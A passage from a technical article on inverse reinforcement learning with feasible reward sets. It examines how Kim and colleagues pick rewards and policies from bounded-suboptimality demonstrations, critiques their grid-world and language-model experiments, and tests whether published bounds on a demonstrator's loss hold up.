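But the learner still has to pick a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues pick the one that maximizes the demonstrators' average return minus the return of a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse than the demonstrators. If no better baseline is available, they suggest a policy that chooses actions at random. With Ann and 41 poor drivers, the demonstrators take the town road 2 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for the random baseline. The rule therefore picks d = −0.11, and the learner takes the ring road. The true regret is 0.6, the same as if the learner had used the maximum-entropy reward. This example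 violates the assumption that the baseline is worse than the demonstrators, but it shows how much the result can depend on the rule for picking a reward.

### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Unlike a posterior, a feasible set contains no probabilities, so the learner can't calculate an expected loss.

One alternative is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across the rewards in the set. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu et al., 2018) does this with the same kind of ε constraint. In the paper's example, an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a different route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards satisfy the constraint, because the expert's route is at most 20 worse than the best one. The method picks the other route because its worst-case return is 90 rather than 70.

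In one of their experiments, an expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a larger one with a fifth type. The learner avoided the unfamiliar terrain completely, because the demonstrations put no bound on how bad it could be. This is sensible if the terrain might be dangerous, but the learner would also avoid a harmless shortcut.

For the set from Ann, Ben and Cal, maximizing the worst-case return means tossing a coin. The two rewards sum to 1, so a coin toss always earns 0.5 on average, while favoring either road would earn less if the other were better. Minimizing the worst-case regret is more useful. It means taking the town road 85 percent of the time, which limits regret to 0.094. This is only slightly better than copying Ann, which limits regret to 0.1 without any inference.

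The learner could also average the rewards in the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives formulas for such averages under three standard models of a single demonstrator. If every value of d from −0.11 to 0.625 gets equal weight, the average is 0.26, which favors the town road. But equal weighting amounts to adopting a prior.

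### Experiments

For large problems, Kim and colleagues replace the linear program with two neural networks, one for r and one for v. They train the networks to raise the demonstrators' average return relative to the baseline, with a penalty for violating the constraints. They check the limit on v only for actions that appear in the data, so they can miss a better policy that nobody demonstrated.

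They tested the exact method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals to other cells. In one test, the first demonstrator knew how to use 1 portal, the second knew 2, and so on up to 20. In another, each demonstrator knew how to use a different portal and ignored the rest. The table shows how much the truly best policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Test | Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
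|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing knowledge | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

These scores don't measure regret. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, and in the example with 41 poor drivers, a reward that leads to regret of 0.6 would score 0.11. The rule for picking a reward makes a constant reward unlikely here, but the table doesn't show how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform.

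The maximum-entropy baseline may also be weak. Kim and colleagues set β = 1 for every demonstrator. With five actions, a uniformly random move then earns an entropy bonus of log 5, or about 1.6, while no step can earn a reward above 1. The model therefore predicts erratic behavior, but these demonstrators moved purposefully and made the same mistakes every time.

In another experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calling tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder in place of each of the others. The trained model compared a correct answer with one that had a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it scored the correct answer higher 64 percent of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75 percent after learning from all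 five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

But the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer with the placeholder in every call, which is the mistake the demonstrators made. Comparing the demonstrators with this baseline isolates their correct calls. The maximum-entropy method didn't receive the baseline, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the bounds.

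### Who could supply the bound

A supervisor might say that a driver's trips are at most ten minutes longer than necessary. Converting this to ε requires knowing how much ten minutes matters relative to everything else the driver cares about, which is part of what the learner is meant to infer. Researchers could instead measure people's losses on tasks with known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues do to estimate β, and assume that people do equally well when pursuing their own goals.

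Poiani and colleagues derive bounds from what is known about how a suboptimal expert differs from the optimal one. If the two differ only in their discount factors, γ and γ′, the loss is at most

2|γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)].

For γ = 0.95 and γ′ = 0.9, the bound is 20, which is also the largest loss possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is correct but rules out no possible loss.

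Another of their formulas can give a bound that is too low. It limits the loss to x/(1 − γ) when the action probabilities of two experts differ by a total of at most x in any state. Suppose a worker earns 1 for each day in a job and can never return after quitting. The optimal expert never quits, while the other quits with a probability of 10 percent each day, so x = 0.2. With γ = 0.95, the formula gives a bound of 4, but the real loss is 13.1, because quitting once ends the earnings for every later day. A learner that used this bound would exclude the true reward.

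If ε is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose value and tightening it while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. In the exact method, you can't tell from constraint violations that a bound is too tight, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint even at ε = 0. You could tell from validation performance, but only if someone can judge it without using the inferred reward.
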